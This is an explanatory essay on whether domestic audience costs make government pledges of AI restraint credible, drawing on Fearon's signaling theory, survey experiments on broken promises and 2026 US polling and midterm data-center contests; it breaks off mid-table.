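# Audience costs of AI restraint pledges in democracies and one-party states

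## What is an audience cost, and when would an AI restraint pledge carry one?

An audience cost is the domestic punishment a leader faces for breaking a public commitment, beyond what he would have faced without making it. The term comes from the study of international crises, where political scientists use it to explain why one government can believe another's threats. A president who announces that he will defend an island and then abandons it may lose votes, allies in the legislature or his office. A foreign government that knows this has some reason to believe the announcement.

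The idea can also apply to promises about artificial intelligence. A government makes a restraint pledge when it publicly commits to limit, slow, test or supervise AI development in its own country for the sake of safety. Even a sincere pledge may do little to convince a rival government, which cannot observe sincerity. But the rival can sometimes tell what would happen to a leader who reneged by abandoning the pledge, weakening it or secretly evading it. If voters, legislators or party colleagues would punish that leader, the rival has reason to believe the pledge without having to trust the leader.

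Theorists worked out the logic of audience costs for threats of war, and a promise to hold back on AI differs from a threat of war in ways that matter to the audience. These differences may limit the advantage that democracies appear to have in making such promises. Their leaders face elections and a free press, while leaders in China, a one-party state where a single party controls access to office, face neither.

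### Fearon's argument

Suppose two governments dispute a piece of territory. Each would fight for it under conditions that only it knows. Each also has a motive to exaggerate its willingness to fight, since a rival that expects a fight may give way. Ordinary diplomatic talk therefore conveys little, because a government that is bluffing makes the same statements as one that would fight.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models this kind of crisis as a war of attrition, a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down after a public commitment incurs an audience cost, because people at home who could punish him are watching, and the cost rises as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who never meant to fight therefore has good reason to get out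 early or stay out of the dispute. Those who remain are more likely to be the ones who would fight, so the rival learns something from their staying that it could not have learned from a private message.

In Fearon's model, the leader who faces the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down in a crisis. Military capabilities and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun. Fearon inferred that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. He added that this might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which states with compatible aims arm against each other out of mistrust.

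One can accept the mechanism without accepting the claim about democracies. The mechanism needs an audience, but that audience need not be an electorate. Kings have had to worry about rival ministers, and Soviet leaders had to worry about the politburo. The model also assumes that audiences punish retreat and works out what would follow, rather than showing that they do.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

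Three years later Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared audience costs with another way of making a statement believable. A leader ties his hands when he creates audience costs that he will suffer later if he fails to follow through, which gives him a new reason to keep the commitment. He sinks costs when he does something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. That money is gone whatever he does next, so the rival can learn from it only because a bluffer would have been less willing to spend it.

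*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the distinction to AI. One of its examples of tying hands is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. A government that makes this commitment faces a penalty only if it later lets an untested model through and somebody objects. The brief's examples of sunk costs include large investments in testbeds and other evaluation facilities. A government that has built a testing laboratory has spent the money whether or not it ever holds a model back.

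CSET also counts licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, though they fit that category less neatly than a building does. Setting up a licensing regime takes money and political effort up front, but ending one usually takes a visible act of repeal, which an audience can punish. Many real AI measures probably combine sunk costs and audience costs in this way. The brief also describes installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the government does, and CSET's examples include accounting tools that track how data centers use AI chips. With reducible costs, a government spends the money at the start but may later get some of it back, as with investments in more interpretable models. Neither depends on anyone at home being angry about a broken promise.

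A government may want to expose itself to punishment at home because doing so can help convince a rival that it will keep its pledge. Suppose two governments would both prefer a mutual slowdown to a race, but each is afraid of slowing down alone. Each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. A leader who can point to the penalty he would face at home for breaking his pledge gives his counterpart a reason to expect restraint, even if the counterpart thinks he is a liar. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* likewise describes costly signals as a way to communicate intentions where trust is low.

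Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that an honest sender also incurs no penalty from a pure tied-hands signal, because it keeps the commitment. Fearon applied the same logic to threats and concluded that a small commitment suggests weakness, since a sender who means it could make a large one without penalty. Something similar might hold for AI pledges. A government that fills its pledge with exceptions may have good legal reasons, but a suspicious rival will wonder why it wanted them. The honest government does give up flexibility. If the rival cheats, or the promised tests turn out to be useless, its leader must either keep a bad promise or incur the penalty for breaking it.

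### From threats to assurances

Fearon's leader issued a threat, whereas a restraint pledge is an assurance, a promise not to do something harmful. But a threat usually includes an assurance too. In an example that Yoder takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, "Stop or I'll shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will save him.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues reasoned in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that if the public punishes leaders because it values consistency between words and deeds, it should punish a broken promise to stay out of a conflict as well as an empty threat to enter one. On that view, a leader who breaks a promise should face audience costs whether the promise was to act or to refrain.

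A leader who has made a threat is tempted to back down, which looks weak, whereas a leader who has pledged AI restraint is tempted to race ahead by waiving tests, lifting limits and letting the country's developers build a more powerful system before the rival does. Breaking the pledge carries an audience cost only if people at home punish the leader for seeking an advantage over a foreign competitor, and many of them may think the leader did the right thing.

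In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adapt Fearon's concept of tying hands. Fearon's leaders make it politically damaging to back down, and Patell and Guest consider how leaders could make it damaging to exploit an advantage. They study a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, even if it gained the ability to do so, which is a narrower but far graver commitment than a slowdown. They find it unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Yoder similarly argues that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader who withdraws a concession to an adversary, and he cites survey experiments in which assurances carried weaker audience costs than threats, or none.

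This doubt applies only partly to AI safety pledges. A promise not to attack China benefits people in China, whereas a promise to test AI systems before release also benefits some people in the country that made it, and they may want the tests whether or not any rival is watching. A safety pledge can therefore have a domestic constituency that a pure promise to an adversary lacks. How large that constituency is, and whether it would oppose a government that claimed to be protecting the national lead, are empirical questions.

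Yoder also objects that a state whose power is growing has every reason to behave well while it is weak, so a rival can learn little from its good behavior about what it will do later. A rival can learn more from a threat, because a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger. Similarly, a government that is behind in AI, or that expects a large lead soon, gains by sounding restrained in the meantime. Restraint can also hurt states that mean it. A state that cuts its forces becomes more exposed to third parties, and a state that slows its AI developers may lose ground to countries that promised nothing. Governments that would have kept a pledge to slow down may therefore decline to make one. Yoder also takes from Fearon the point that commitments meant to last for years are hard to tie to any one leader. A threat made in a two-week crisis binds the leader who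 made it, but an AI pledge may come due under a successor who never agreed to it.

Patell and Guest use a small model to show the effects and limits of a penalty for reneging. One state is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, and its rival cannot tell whether it is restrained or aggressive. The state pledges not to exploit its lead and will incur a penalty *m* if it does. The rival then either attacks at once, which imposes a loss of *c* on each side, or waits. If it waits, the first state gains its lead and decides whether to exploit it. For an aggressive state, exploitation is worth *V* before the penalty and *V* − *m* after it, while keeping the pledge is worth zero. An aggressive state therefore keeps its pledge only if *m* is at least *V*.

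In the basic version of this model, the pledge never reveals which kind of state made it. Suppose only restrained states made the pledge and the rival held off whenever it heard one. An aggressive state would then make it too, because the worst it could get by doing so is zero, and an attack would leave it with −*c*. So both kinds make the pledge. It reassures the rival only by changing what the state will later want to do, and it does that only when the penalty is big enough. (Whether any domestic penalty could match the gains from a truly dominant lead is a separate difficulty.)

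Sunk costs work less well in this setting. They are paid in advance, so they don't change the later decision. Patell and Guest add that an aggressive state gains more from calming its rival than a restrained one does, because it gets the chance to dominate, so it will match whatever the restrained state spends. On this reasoning, a worried rival would learn very little from the money spent on an expensive testing laboratory about how its owner will behave after pulling ahead. The argument is strongest when pulling ahead would bring a decisive advantage, and somewhat weaker for a modest pledge about testing, where the gain from cheating is smaller and the rival is not considering a preventive war.

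### Inconsistency cost and policy cost

A leader who breaks a promise may lose popularity for two reasons. People may dislike that he said one thing and did another, which is an inconsistency cost. They may also dislike what he did and would have disliked it even if he had never promised anything, which is a policy cost.

In a hypothetical example, two prime ministers, A and B, each allow a company to release a powerful AI model without safety tests. A had promised that no such model would be released untested, and loses ten points of approval. B had made no promise and loses six. The policy cost is six points, since B lost that many without breaking a promise. A's other four points are the inconsistency cost, which is the only part that counts as an audience cost in the strict sense.

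If voters instead worry about falling behind a foreign rival and welcome the release, B gains five points. A gains the same five but loses four for breaking his word, so he comes out one point ahead. The audience cost is still four points, but it is now too small to deter him. A finding that people dislike broken promises therefore does not settle whether a restraint pledge would hold, and a poll showing that people want AI regulation does not show that a pledge adds any restraint beyond what that preference already provides.

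### Three conditions

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that scholars had been too quick to treat audience costs as particular to democracies. In a statistical comparison of military disputes, she found that most types of autocracy signaled about as well as democracies. Her three conditions for audience costs are a useful checklist for any regime.

For a pledge to carry an audience cost, someone at home must be able to punish the leader for breaking it. In a democracy, people do this mostly by voting, and the law protects those who organize against the government. In a one-party state, it depends on elite coordination, the ability of senior insiders to agree on punishing or removing the leader without being caught first. Under personalist rule, where the leader controls appointments and the security services, an insider who sounds out a colleague risks arrest, so those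 who might punish the leader stay quiet.

That audience must also think worse of a leader who makes a commitment and retreats than of one who never made it. Weeks saw no clear reason why authoritarian elites should mind an empty threat less than voters do. A failed bluff damages the country's credibility or exposes the leader as incompetent, and a politburo would object to either. These reasons are weaker when the leader breaks an assurance rather than a threat. A leader who quietly drops an AI pledge and gains a lead may look competent to his colleagues.

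Finally, outsiders must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. For threats, in Weeks's account, a foreign government needs to know only that somebody could remove the leader. It does not need to read opinion polls or know what each faction wants, because it can more or less assume that the audience dislikes bluffing. With a restraint pledge, a rival cannot assume that the audience wants it kept, so it has to see this as well as the audience's power, which is much harder to do from abroad.

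A leader pays an audience cost only if the audience finds out about the broken pledge. In a military crisis it usually does, because troop movements are easy to see. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) ties audience costs to citizens' ability to punish a policy that they would reject if they knew as much about it as the leader does. In its model, citizens can learn about the policy from politicians, who have motives of their own, and from media that are noisy and possibly biased. Learning is harder still with AI, because private companies lead much of the innovation, as CSET notes, and a government can renege invisibly by failing to check whether a company ran the tests it was supposed to run.

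### A worked example

These pieces fit into one inequality. A leader who cares only about his own position will keep a restraint pledge if

(chance that reneging is discovered) × (chance of punishment once discovered) × (loss to the leader) > gain from reneging.

The left side is his expected loss. It corresponds to the penalty *m* in Patell and Guest, except that their penalty is certain and he suffers this one only if people find out and then act. "Discovered" means discovered by the audience that could punish him.

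All the numbers below are invented. In all four cases, the leader gains 10 units by reneging. The penalty for losing office is 50 units for a democratic leader and 200 for the leader of a one-party state, because he may lose his liberty as well.

| Invented case | Chance of discovery | Chance of punishment | Loss to leader | Expected loss | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, voters want restraint | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50 | 16 | Yes |
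| Democracy, voters want to win the race | 0.8 | 0.1 | 50 | 4 | No |
| One-party state, collective leadership | 0.9 | 0.1 | 200 | 18 | Yes |
| One-party state, personalist rule | 0.9 | 0.02 | 200 | 3.6 | No |

In the democracy, discovery is likely and voters can punish the leader, but they may not want to. With these figures, the pledge holds only if the chance of punishment exceeds 0.25, which depends on what the public thinks of restraint. In the one-party state, insiders will probably notice that the leader has changed course, but the chance of punishment is again in doubt, this time because colleagues who object may be unable to act together. The threshold there is lower, a little under 0.06, because the leader would lose much more if punished. If the audience were the general public of the one-party state instead of its elite, censorship would also reduce the chance of discovery.

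Even in the favorable democratic case, secrecy or a short remaining term can make the expected audience cost too small to deter reneging. If the government evades its pledge quietly and the chance of discovery falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the expected loss drops from 16 to 6, which is less than the gain from reneging. A leader in his last months of office, with perhaps 10 units left to lose, faces an expected loss of only 3.2 even with voters who want restraint.

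The same case also shows how a pledge can appear to work without changing the government's decision. Suppose voters object to untested AI itself, so that 0.3 of the 0.4 chance of punishment would exist without any pledge. The expected policy cost is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 50, or 12 units, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the government would have held back anyway. The audience cost created by the pledge is the remaining 4 units. A rival could rely on this restraint only while voters kept objecting to untested AI, because 4 units alone would not outweigh the gain.

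The rival also acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. In the one-party state with a collective leadership, the chance of punishment is 0.1 and the pledge would hold. A foreign government that mistakes this state for personalist rule will put the chance at 0.02, calculate an expected loss of 3.6, and conclude that the leader is free to break the pledge. It will then race, even though the leader would have kept the pledge.

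## Do citizens in democracies punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint?

Citizens in survey experiments usually disapprove of a leader who breaks a public commitment. Most of these experiments are about threats of war, and others cover trade and climate agreements. The few that test a promise to stay out of a conflict give mixed results. An AI pledge differs from all of these, so the experiments are more useful for showing what raises or lowers the penalty than for predicting its size.

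### The standard experiment

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured audience costs by randomly varying a president's behavior in a hypothetical crisis. American survey respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he threatened to send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in approval should come from the empty threat.

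Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made the threat. Tomz also varied the attacker's regime, motives and power, as well as the interests at stake, and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, with larger costs at higher levels of escalation. When asked why they disapproved, 72 percent of respondents answered that the president had said one thing and done another. Most worried about the country's reputation for resolve, while a minority simply objected to dishonesty.

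Researchers have since repeated the design many times, including in China. Respondents read a few sentences about what the president promised and what he then did, so the design measures only how much people punish a broken promise once they know about it. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that real publics are so well informed, since most people know little about foreign policy.

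### What are people punishing?

Unlike the president who stays out, the president who backs down in Tomz's experiment both threatened force and failed to follow through. Some respondents may dislike the threat itself, and Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this disapproval a belligerence cost. To separate it from the inconsistency cost, researchers can include a president who threatens force and then uses it. He has kept his word, so if people like him less than a president who stayed out, inconsistency cannot be the reason. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

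Voters should not punish a government for belligerence when it breaks a restraint pledge, since a promise to test AI models threatens nobody. Whatever part of the 16 points was a penalty for belligerence therefore does not apply. Breaking the pledge might even please some voters, because those who thought it naive will have disapproved when the leader made it and may be glad when he drops it.

The balance between the two costs also depends on who supports the leader. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) cites Kertzer and Brutger for the finding that liberals are less likely than conservatives to care about inconsistency. If that holds for AI and conservatives are also warier of concessions to a foreign rival, many of the voters most bothered by a broken promise would be people who never wanted the pledge of restraint.

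In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis argue that the experiments mostly measure punishment for perceived incompetence rather than inconsistency. By incompetence they mean failing to get the outcome that the audience wanted or expected. The scenario respondents usually read doesn't explain why the president backed down, so they fill in a reason, and many may decide that he misjudged the enemy. In one of the pair's experiments, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

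They also told some respondents that the president's advisers in the Pentagon expected an intervention to succeed, and others that the advisers expected it to fail. When success looked likely, people thought less of a president who had stayed out from the start, so the gap between him and the president who backed down shrank. The measured audience cost thus depended on the expected outcome of an intervention, which most earlier experiments had left respondents to guess.

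This suggests that voters will punish a broken restraint pledge less than an abandoned threat. A president who threatens and then retreats appears to have made a mistake, whereas a leader who drops an AI pledge and gains a lead may look competent, at least for a while. If an untested model later causes an accident, he will look incompetent, but he would have looked just as incompetent without a pledge, so any punishment would be for the policy rather than the broken promise.

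In another test, Nomikos and Sambanis told some of their American respondents the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. Respondents still disapproved of a leader who backed down, even though America's reputation was not at stake. Nomikos takes this as evidence that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, rather than wanting to protect the national honor. A general dislike could apply to promises about anything, including AI. But if people feel it even toward leaders who have no power over them, it may be too mild to change many votes.

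### Promises to stay out of a war

The closest comparison to a restraint pledge in this research is a promise not to fight, which leaders have broken before. Abraham Lincoln said in his 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but by the end of June he had authorized an attack on Confederate forces in Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then led the country into it. The political scientist Kai Quek calls the penalty for breaking such a promise a "Type II" audience cost, to distinguish it from the penalty for an empty threat.

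Levy and colleagues tested both penalties in one experiment between June and August 2014. They recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The respondents were younger, more educated and more often male than the population, though the results were similar across subgroups. Each respondent read one of six versions of a story about an invasion like the one in Tomz's survey.

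| What the president said | What he then did | Reason given | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

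To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ultimately took the same action. Among presidents who stayed out, approval was 22 points lower for the one who had threatened to fight. Among presidents who sent troops, it was 12 points lower for the one who had promised to stay out (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 19 points). Breaking a promise to stay out therefore lowered approval about half as much as making an empty threat.

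A leader deciding whether to break a promise he has already made faces a different comparison, between how popular he will be if he keeps it and if he breaks it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, raised this issue for threats, pointing out that Tomz had shown a penalty for backing down without comparing it to the penalty for going to war. The table allows the comparison for both threats and promises to stay out. A president who had threatened force was 24 points more popular if he used it than if he backed down, while one who had promised to stay out was only 10 points more popular if he kept that promise than if he broke it.

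The 12-point figure may also overstate the audience cost in the strict sense. Levy and colleagues compare the president who broke his promise to stay out with one who threatened to send troops and then did so. If respondents gave the second president some credit for following through, part of the gap reflects that credit rather than punishment of the first. A president who had said nothing and then intervened would be a better baseline, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that silence might produce a different response from a promise to stay out.

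Their follow-up questions help explain why the penalty for a broken assurance was smaller. An empty threat raised the share of respondents who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, whereas a broken promise to stay out raised it by only 8. Respondents also saw little damage to the country's reputation when the president broke his promise to stay out. However, the empty threat and the broken promise each raised the share who said other countries would doubt future American promises by more than 30 points. People seem to have understood that a broken assurance makes the next one harder to believe, and many were prepared to accept that.

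Respondents may also have made excuses for the president. Those who read about a broken promise to stay out were 8 points more likely to believe that he had learned something new than those who read about an empty threat. Levy and colleagues also suggest that the wording mattered. The president's threat specified what would trigger it, but his promise to stay out had no conditions, and respondents may have read it as applying only "at this time". An AI pledge could have the same weakness. A government that promises "responsible development" can do almost anything without obviously contradicting itself. A violation would be easier to see if the government had promised that no model above a stated size would go on sale before a named agency had tested it.

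When Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021, citizens still punished empty threats but were no less supportive of a president who went in after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). The interval in the original study reached as low as 4 points, so both studies are compatible with a small penalty, which other considerations could easily outweigh. Research on assurances more broadly remains divided. In contrast to the experiments Yoder cites, a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, cited by Patell and Guest, found that audience costs can make assurances credible.

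### Agreements on trade and climate

A pledge about AI testing concerns how a government regulates its own industry, and in this respect it resembles a trade agreement more than a promise to stay out of a war. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) used an experiment on trade to test whether people care more about leaders keeping their word or about the policy itself. News that a policy broke an international agreement affected only respondents who had no opinion on trade. Respondents who already had an opinion judged the policymaker by whether they liked the policy.

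If people react to AI pledges in the same way, a pledge will make little difference to anyone with firm views. It could still affect undecided people, who may be numerous because the subject is so technical. But people with no opinion about AI policy are probably also the least likely to hear that a ministry has weakened a testing rule.

Criticism from abroad can bring a breach to voters' attention. In survey experiments on the Paris climate agreement, Tingley and Tomz found that criticism by foreign countries increased Americans' support for complying with it. But the Paris agreement has nearly two hundred parties that can complain. If only the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, the loudest complaint about American cheating would come from China, the country American voters had been told they were racing. A wider agreement would at least include critics whom those voters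 have less reason to distrust.

### The excuse that a rival is racing ahead

Even where people would punish a broken promise, a leader can often avoid punishment by justifying it. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, told some respondents that the president had abandoned his threat after receiving new information. His approval was 39 percent, against 33 percent for a president who had never become involved, though the difference was not statistically significant. Levy and colleagues' later experiment found a clear benefit from the same kind of explanation. A president who backed out because of new information had 65 percent approval, 14 points more than one who had stayed out all along.

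Citing new information removed the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict, but it brought no reward. A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops, citing new information, had 51 percent approval, the same as a president who promised to stay out and did. A president who threatened to fight and then did so had 53 percent approval, which was statistically indistinguishable from 51 percent.

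The treatment claimed both that new intelligence showed intervention to be in the American interest and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues tested the two claims separately in a follow-up survey and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence claim slightly more. An appeal to the national interest alone may be enough to reduce the penalty. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that a president who described a retreat as in America's interest faced a smaller penalty, even among his opponents.

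Some excuses for breaking a promise reduce the punishment more than others. *To War or Not to War* tested ways for a Japanese government to justify backing down after China takes a limited area by surprise. Suing China in an international court and asking the United Nations to intervene reduced the audience cost most. Stressing the economic cost of a conflict was the only approach that did not reduce it. A military crisis is very different from AI regulation, but the results suggest that people are more forgiving when a leader offers an alternative than when he says keeping his word is too expensive. A government that wanted to abandon compulsory AI tests might therefore do better to announce talks on a global standard than to complain about the burden on companies.

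A government might also abandon only part of its pledge. *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) considers how leaders might reduce audience costs by replacing a threat with something milder, such as sanctions instead of force. A government could similarly make a compulsory AI test voluntary, or shorten the test until it catches very little. Voters would then have to decide whether the government had broken its promise at all.

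Suppose a president has promised not to allow the release of powerful AI models without safety tests. He then announces that, according to intelligence reports, China has stopped testing its own models and will soon overtake the United States. His security advisers agree that the tests must end. This justification combines everything that reduced the penalty in Levy and colleagues' experiment, and adds misconduct by the other side. Lincoln and Wilson had that excuse too, since Confederate forces had bombarded Fort Sumter and German ships had attacked at sea. The justification also makes the president look competent, which addresses the concern Nomikos and Sambanis consider most important.

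Nobody in the experiment disputed the new information. In a real debate, opposition politicians might demand to see the intelligence, and scientists might say that the rival was nowhere near a breakthrough. But much of the evidence would be secret, and outsiders would struggle to check what was happening inside a Chinese laboratory, whereas everyone could see the guns at Fort Sumter.

A leader who breaks a pledge and claims that the rival cheated will sometimes be telling the truth. If both governments promised to hold back and one of them cheated, the other has good reason to stop holding back, and a public that punished it for doing so would be holding it to a one-sided agreement. But voters may not be able to tell whether a president has caught a rival cheating or made it up, and a rival that is keeping its side of the agreement has to allow for a false accusation. The governments could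 partly address this by stating in advance what evidence would release each of them from its promise, such as a finding by inspectors whom both accept. A leader who reneged without such a finding would have more trouble justifying the decision.

### Is there any sign of audience costs in history?

Some scholars doubt that audience costs have mattered much outside surveys. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders prefer to keep their options open and so rarely make the clear commitments the theory requires. They also argued that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches the leader's earlier words. Marc Trachtenberg was similarly skeptical in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). All three scholars studied in detail crises where audience costs should have been most visible, and found little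 evidence of them.

Both arguments seem to apply to AI. Officials have good reason to phrase a safety pledge loosely when they do not know what the technology will look like in two years. If the economy is growing and nothing has gone badly wrong, voters may not care much what the government promised at a summit.

Gartzke and Lupu share some of this ambivalence about the theory but don't think case studies can refute it. The historical argument depends on what leaders intended when they spoke in public, as John F. Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis, and the documents may not record those intentions. A leader who deliberately exposed himself to public anger would be unwise to write that down, because people who learned of the plan might refuse to go along with it. He may not even have thought of it in those terms. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, adds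 that Trachtenberg ignored how the theory had developed since 1994, and finds the evidence in many of Trachtenberg's cases unpersuasive.

Statistical comparisons of democracies and autocracies also have problems. Gartzke and Lupu note that the usual datasets include many disputes in which no leader made a threat. Even if democracies fare better in crises, the cause may be whatever made them democratic, or some advantage unrelated to audience costs.

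The main reply to the skeptics is that the leaders who would suffer most for breaking a commitment are the least likely to break one, since they either keep their commitments or avoid making them. The historical record therefore contains few large punishments even if the threat of punishment is strong. The broken promises it does contain come disproportionately from leaders who expected to get away with it.

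*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a defender trying to convince an attacker that it will resist. The defender can spend money up front or expose itself to an audience cost. When sufficiently large audience costs are available, the defender never incurs them in equilibrium, where each side is doing the best it can given what the other does, and it ends up better off than if it had spent the money. But the audience cost has to be larger than the spending would have been, because a bluffer incurs it only if the bluff fails. In a hypothetical case where a bluff works 80 percent of the time and is worth 10 units when it does, spending 8 units up front is enough to make bluffing pointless. A penalty incurred only in the other 20 percent of cases would have to reach 40 units to have the same effect.

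Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to estimate these unseen penalties in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018). They modeled repeated disputes in which leaders anticipate the penalty for backing down, and calculated how often countries with a given audience cost should start disputes, stand firm, escalate or retreat. They then estimated audience costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best fit the actual record. The method can detect a penalty that no leader ever incurred, but only if leaders reason roughly as the model assumes.

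The reply also suggests that the vague pledges Snyder and Borghard observed may be evidence that audience costs exist and that politicians fear them. A leader who expected no punishment for breaking his word would have little reason to choose his words so carefully. But vague pledges would do little to reassure a rival government, which needs a pledge specific enough for voters to notice when a leader breaks it. Nor does the reply show that audience costs are strong, because a lack of punished leaders is as compatible with voters who do not care as it is with strong audience costs.

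## Do voters punish governments that loosen AI safety rules?

In opinion polls, most American voters prefer stricter AI rules, even at some risk to the country's lead over China. In November 2026, they also voted out many of the politicians friendliest to the AI industry. But the polls did not ask about broken promises, and the campaign was mostly about prices and data centers. Both are therefore better evidence that voters punish governments for loose AI rules than that they punish them for breaking a pledge, which would be an audience cost.

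### Safety against the lead over China

Between April 3 and 7, 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and protecting America's lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority chose stricter rules even when told that this could hand the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted it than not. The firm got a similar result in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

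Two other surveys seem to point the other way. In spring 2025, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent answered 6 or higher, including 37 percent who answered 10. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question between June 22 and 28, 2026. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important.

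The same person could give all of these answers without contradicting herself. RAND and Pew asked whether leadership matters without mentioning a trade-off, while Change Research specified one. In its 2025 survey, a majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down, but a majority also preferred stricter rules when they had to choose. The gap between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent probably comes partly from the answer scales. Someone who answers 6 out of 10 on RAND's scale might well tell Pew that leadership is "somewhat important", and adding that group brings Pew's figure to 77 percent.

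The surveys do not show how voters would react to a president who justified looser rules by saying that China was about to win. Many would find the claim about China easy to believe. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was already ahead in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. The excuse might work better with a Republican president's supporters than with a Democratic president's, since 54 percent of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. But people who already think China is ahead and still want stricter rules may not be persuaded.

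### The 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Donald Trump's second administration had courted technology leaders and promoted AI as central to economic growth. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). They also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, with platforms that took a hard line on data centers (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

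AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, in exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). About three quarters of voters told NBC News on election day that they opposed building a data center in their community (Mansoor, *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, 2026).

Other polls suggest the issue matters to a much smaller share of voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, told a webinar that the firm found AI drove the votes of only 1 percent of people, the lowest of all the options it offered. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3 percent called data centers the most important issue facing the country. The wording of the questions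 explains much of the difference. A voter can call five issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Someone who votes on the cost of living, and who blames data centers for her electricity bill, would be counted in the "over half" but not in the 3 percent.

Voters were clearest when they could decide on data centers directly. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, counted 41 local contests, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois seven. Four Ohio communities banned data centers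 that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others banned all data centers.

These data center bans physically limit AI development, because developers need computing power to train and run their models. However, a town that rejects a data center may only send it to the next county, and a building ban doesn't ensure that anyone tests the models.

### Money and candidates

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs that fought over AI policy during the campaign. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president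 Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Published spending totals cover different things. The advertising total below comes from the data firm AdImpact. The advocacy group Climate Power cited it in a memo, which NJTODAY.NEWS summarized in *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The figure for party primaries comes from Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The largest total for super PACs comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and includes the cryptocurrency industry.

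| What the figure covers | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Ads mentioning AI data centers, in 137 races | $311 million, of which Democrats spent $234 million and Republicans $71 million | NJTODAY.NEWS |
| AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate contests | $79 million | Stan |
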